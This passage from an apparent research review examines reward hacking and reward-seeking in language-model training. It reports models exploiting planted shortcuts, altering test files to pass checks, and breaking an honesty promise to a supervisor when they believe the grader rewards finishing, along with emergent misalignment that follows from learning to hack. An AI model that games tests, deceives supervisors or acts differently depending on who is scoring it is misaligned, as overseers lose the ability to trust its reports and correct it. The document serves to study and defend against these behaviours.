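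Both methods assume that the more resource-intensive check is right. That is reasonable for programs, but experts disagree about many norms, and graders on a panel are less independent than they look. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading graders overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

A developer can also use an audit only to measure the model, so that training never optimizes the model to pass it. The developer has to repeat the audit on new outputs as training goes on, because a checker that was accurate for the original model may be wrong about most outputs of the trained one, as in the clinic example. This kind of audit misses violations that are too rare to appear in its sample. It also misses errors in the norm if the auditor works from the same faulty rules as the checker.

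### Planted exploits

The remaining method tests whether a model will take a shortcut when it finds one. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to 21 text games. Depending on the game, the file system contained the hidden solution, source code with a bug that made winning easy, or the opponent's instructions, which the model could read or edit. A program recorded every time a model used one of these shortcuts, so the researchers did not need a grader to decide whether it had cheated.

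The twelve models compared took a planted shortcut in 17.2% of trials on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A low rate for one shortcut did not predict a low rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of trials but looked at the hidden solution in 10%. In experiments with five of the models, cheating became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. When the models played a word game ten times in a row, a model that cheated once almost always cheated again.

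A developer could use the same method to check whether a model follows norms. For example, the developer could give the clinic's assistant access to a fictitious patient's file that it doesn't need for its task, and have a program record whether it opens the file or repeats anything from it. The result would be easy to interpret only if the written policy clearly forbids opening the file. In some of the games, the instructions contained only the rules of play, so a model that read an accessible file may not have known that this counted as cheating.

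Tests with planted exploits show only whether a model takes the shortcuts that the designer planted. A model might avoid an obviously misplaced file and still exploit a checker's failure to recognize paraphrases. It might also behave better because it recognizes the file as a test. A model that passes every such test can still earn reward for mistakes that look like ordinary answers, because the checker may have errors that nobody has found.

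## Whether trained compliance carries over to new situations

A model that complies throughout training may have learned the norm, or it may have learned to satisfy whatever checker scores it. Both kinds of model earn the same reward as long as the checker rewards exactly what the norm requires.

Some trained compliance carries over to new situations. Yu's agents made fewer forbidden calls on office tasks after training only on banking and travel, and Lan's models leaked less in long agent traces after training on short messages. Both explanations fit these results, because a model trying to please its grader would have no reason to behave differently on the new tasks.

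To tell the explanations apart, researchers need situations in which the norm and the grader call for different actions. Suppose the clinic's assistant must not send a patient's record to an insurer without consent. The two hypotheses predict:

| Situation | The model learned the norm | The model learned to satisfy its grader |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary test case | Withholds the record | Withholds the record |
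| The model believes the grader rewards sending records, though the clinic forbids it | Withholds the record | Sends it |
| The model believes the checker misses paraphrases | Leaves out the diagnosis | May paraphrase the diagnosis |
| The model believes nobody will score the conversation | Withholds the record | Hard to predict |

Many trained models fit neither description. An assistant that turns away every insurer may just have learned a habit that earned reward, without representing a grader internally. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader.

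### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, created the conflict by changing models' beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. One copy read that the grader preferred list comprehensions and that users preferred for-loops. (These are two ways to build a list in the programming language Python, and neither is better.) The other copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

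(rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

which is positive if the model sides with the grader.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

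The documents also had to describe two authorities that disagreed, because when they described only one, models assumed that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions. The researchers tested the final method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time.

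They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that improved its capabilities without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more on average. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little over the run. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

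The result closest to a norm comes from a task in which the model can finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership prefers honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

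The late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted, so the 9% figure alone does not show that it was honest. Without any documents, it broke the promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition.

These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The promise test also compares only two stages of one run, and the upward trend was stronger in some coding evaluations than in others. The early version's rates are harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that exposure to so much text about honesty itself had an effect.

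In an independent replication posted on LessWrong, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). RLVR therefore does not always make a model more reward-seeking. The amount of training, the range of tasks and the model's ability to reason about its situation could all matter, but one failed replication is not enough to tell which of them does.

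### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Developers usually respond to narrow habits by training on more varied tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. However, the framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

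A simplified example shows why. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that earned reward in that round. A habit that works only for refunds starts with a weight of 100, and reward-seeking starts with a weight of 1. After ten rounds of refund tasks, both have doubled ten times, so the habit still has 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. If the ten rounds instead cover ten different procedures, including refunds, the habit doubles once, to 200, while reward-seeking doubles ten times, to 1,024. Reward-seeking then has about five times the weight of the habit.

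*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a separate mathematical model. In this model, training has to be more diverse for reward-seeking to dominate if reward-seeking is rarer at the start, but enough diversity can make up for a very low starting probability.

Following a written policy also works across many environments. In the example, this strategy would double ten times too if compliance always earned the reward. Varied tasks can therefore remove narrow habits, such as recognizing prohibited cases by their resemblance to court records, without determining whether the model learns to follow norms or to please graders. That depends on how common each strategy was at the start and how often the reward departs from the norm. Whenever the checker accepts a violation that a model can find, training reinforces reward-seeking but may not reinforce honest compliance. Developers who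 vary their tasks therefore need accurate checkers for all of them.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has evidence from real training runs that both factors matter. The model's behavior before reinforcement learning predicted its behavior afterwards, but the frequency of a behavior could change dramatically in between. Predictions improved when they also took into account how much the reward favored each behavior. For the reward itself, the report uses the equation

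rate of increase in reward = k × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of rollouts and k is a constant. This matches the rule that a group of equal rewards teaches nothing. With k fitted on a single run, predicted and actual gains in the parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. The developers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes against unwanted habits like unnecessary formatting. A rare privacy violation would be harder to predict this way, because its starting frequency is hard to measure.

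### What learning to cheat does to other behavior

*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a simple environment for studying how cheating begins. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, a correct answer is 2 × 3 + 7. One file holds the problem and another holds the test, and the model can alter the test. A hack is any attempt that passes the test with a wrong answer, so a program can count hacks exactly.

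*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used this environment to compare training methods. With ordinary RLVR, the model quickly learned to exploit the test. The paper's own method adds a learned reward for outputs that resemble demonstrations. A model trained this way solved nearly as many problems as one trained on the true reward and rarely cheated, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks.

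This is probably because the learned reward compares how often a behavior appears in the model's outputs and in the demonstrations. If 60% of the model's outputs alter the test and only 10% of the demonstrations do, altering the test suggests that an output came from the model, so the learned reward will penalize it. A clinic could use records of how its staff handled past requests as demonstrations, as long as the staff usually followed the rules. *Right in the Right Way* cautions that the method will not always prevent hacking.

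Training a model to cheat on one kind of task can also affect its behavior on others. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on coding tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The documents used to change those beliefs described the grader's preferences and not how to cheat, so the model's sensitivity to graders extended beyond the hacks it had practiced.

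Training on overt reward hacking makes misaligned behavior more common on prompts unlike those in training, according to Højmark and colleagues' summary of work that includes a November 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The summary attributes this to models coming to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. The effect, called emergent misalignment, also occurs when models learn other narrow faults, such as writing insecure code.

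How the training prompt describes the hack affects how the model's behavior generalizes. The Anthropic study also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but because it is following instructions, the training is less likely to generalize to disobedience or deceit. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy and cite later work in which models still generalized in undesirable ways.

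Inoculation is an awkward remedy when the training is meant to teach norms. If the clinic's checker accepts any reply that mentions a signed consent form, the developer could tell the assistant during training that it may mention a form that doesn't exist. That might keep the assistant from learning to lie in other ways, but it would still practice lying about consent forms, so it is better to have the checker confirm that the form exists. Inoculation is more useful against exploits that developers expect but have not yet identified.

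### Whether ordinary training weakens safety

Developers often train models with RLVR on mathematics and code after safety training. In the Amazon study *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues conclude that this preserves safety. They gave models from the Qwen2.5 family 1,418 harmful prompts before and after further training. Averaged over their tests, RLVR reduced the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while training models to imitate worked solutions increased it by 24.8 points.

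That average conceals a difference between models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the largest test, which has 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | Before | Further training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6 | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6 | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | RLVR, mathematics | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | RLVR, code | 14.9 |
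| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | RLVR, mathematics | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | RLVR, mathematics | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | Imitation (s1.1) | 50.3 |

The improvement came from a mathematics model that answered most harmful prompts to begin with. The other four RLVR models gave harmful answers slightly more often. Most of these increases could be due to chance, but one model's rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is nearly four standard errors. On the four smaller tests, that model's count of harmful answers stayed about level or changed by only a few prompts.

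The comparison with imitation is also less fair than it looks, because RLVR barely changed the 32-billion-parameter model's mathematical ability. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more problem out of 30, whereas the imitation models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A method that changes a model very little will usually have little effect on its safety too. A better test would compare the two methods at the same level of mathematical ability.

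Cho and colleagues also explain when safety should survive. They group answers by type. Let g be the probability that a type of answer succeeds at the task, s the probability that it is safe, and β the weight of the KL penalty. At the optimum of training,

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / (average of w), where w = e^(g/β)

with the covariance and the average taken over the original model's answers. If safety has nothing to do with success, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. This is plausible for arithmetic, where a willingness to help with crimes doesn't help anyone add.

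It is less plausible for agents, because breaking a norm is often a quick way to finish a task. Suppose an office assistant skips the consent check in 20% of its attempts. It finishes 60% of the tasks when it skips the check and 40% when it doesn't. If training favored only successful attempts, the share without a check would rise to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

although the reward never mentioned consent. The experiments by Cho and colleagues do not cover this case, since their rewards were for correct mathematics and working code. A developer who trains agents to complete tasks should therefore keep the relevant norms in the reward, even if earlier training already taught them.

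### Keeping the same answer when the wording changes

A model may refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when the user puts it in a story. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to make behavior depend on a request's intent instead of its form. They wrote several versions of each problem. Some were multiple-choice or true-or-false questions whose answers a program could check. Others were open-ended prompts, including disguised harmful requests, whose answers a language model graded.

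Their method adds a penalty to GRPO:

(average reward on the checkable versions − average reward on an open version)²

A simple penalty of this kind lets the model close the gap by getting worse at the checkable questions. Wang and colleagues prevent this by treating the checkable score as a fixed target, so the penalty changes only the open answers. Training reinforces good open answers more strongly when open answers score below the target, and limits their reinforcement when they score suspiciously above it, since the grader may be rewarding answers that don't deserve it.

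The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. They tested it on prompts written by different models and procedures from those used for the training prompts. The table gives the percentage of safety prompts it handled correctly and, for each subject, the percentage of problems where it handled every version correctly:

| Training | Safety, single prompts | Safety, every version | Moral reasoning, every version | Mathematics, every version |
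|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with a two-way penalty | 62.3 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO with a fixed target | 88.2 | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.1 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 88.5 |

Requiring a model to get every version right is a strict test. A model that handles each of five versions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 59% of groups. Still, GPT-5.2 and the model with a fixed target did about equally well on single safety prompts, but the fixed-target model was much more consistent.

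Wang and colleagues also tried a deliberately bad checker, which rewarded open answers for containing refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". With ordinary GRPO, the model earned nearly full reward but scored badly with a stricter judge. With the fixed target, it also earned the keyword reward but remained safe, because the checkable questions had supplied the information that the keyword search lacked.

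This is encouraging for norms because a legal verdict is often easier to check than a message. A developer could use questions about whether a disclosure is permitted as the fixed target for an assistant's emails. This approach would address the gap PrivacyLens found between models' judgments and their actions, though Wang and colleagues did not test privacy. Their safety prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so a high score could also come partly from refusing too much.

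Someone still has to decide which differences in context should not matter. A harmful request is still harmful inside a story, but a doctor and a marketing company that ask for the same record in the same words should get different answers. Consistency also doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since a model that predicts that its grader will score a disclosure poorly will withhold the information however the user phrases the request.

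### Good behavior that spreads to other subjects

Good conduct learned in training might spread to other tasks, as cheating can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure, and mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing.

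In a more demanding version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model only on conversations about health, and it still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. When they left health and science out of the training data, the model improved on medical conversations scored against physicians' rubrics. These results are hard to explain if the model learned only one written policy or a narrow habit.

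Good benchmark results do not rule out reward-seeking, because a model that had learned what graders tend to like would also score well. Two further tests put the model under pressure. It was better than the comparison model at resisting prompts to adopt a harmful persona, and it remained equally responsive to helpful instructions. It also resisted training on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the resistance.

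In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with open data, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Developers therefore can't count on the effect without testing for it.

### From small models and code to norms in frontier models

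Small models are a poor guide to reward-seeking because a model has to represent its grader before it can aim to please it, and more capable models are better at representing graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. The result on Olmo 3 is therefore weak reassurance about the strongest models. So are the encouraging results from Cho and colleagues, whose largest model had 32 billion parameters and received little additional training by current standards.

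Programming tasks contain obvious signs of what will earn reward, such as test files, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they measured. Email-writing tasks contain fewer such signs, so privacy training by itself may produce less reward-seeking. But frontier developers train the same model on code and on norms. In the o3 run, training for capabilities made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted, even though the training did not reward reward-seeking as such. A model could carry that tendency into tasks where a norm applies, even if the checker for that norm were perfect.

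The evidence is strong enough to justify testing frontier models for reward-seeking after norm training, but not to predict how much reward-seeking a given model will show. For the clinic's assistant, a developer could save versions throughout training and make two copies of each. The developer would give one copy documents saying that the grader rewards sending records to insurers and the clinic forbids it, and give the other copy documents saying the reverse. If the assistant has learned to follow the clinic's rules, the first copy should keep withholding records. If the first copy starts sending them and the second withholds them, the assistant's earlier compliance depended on its grader.
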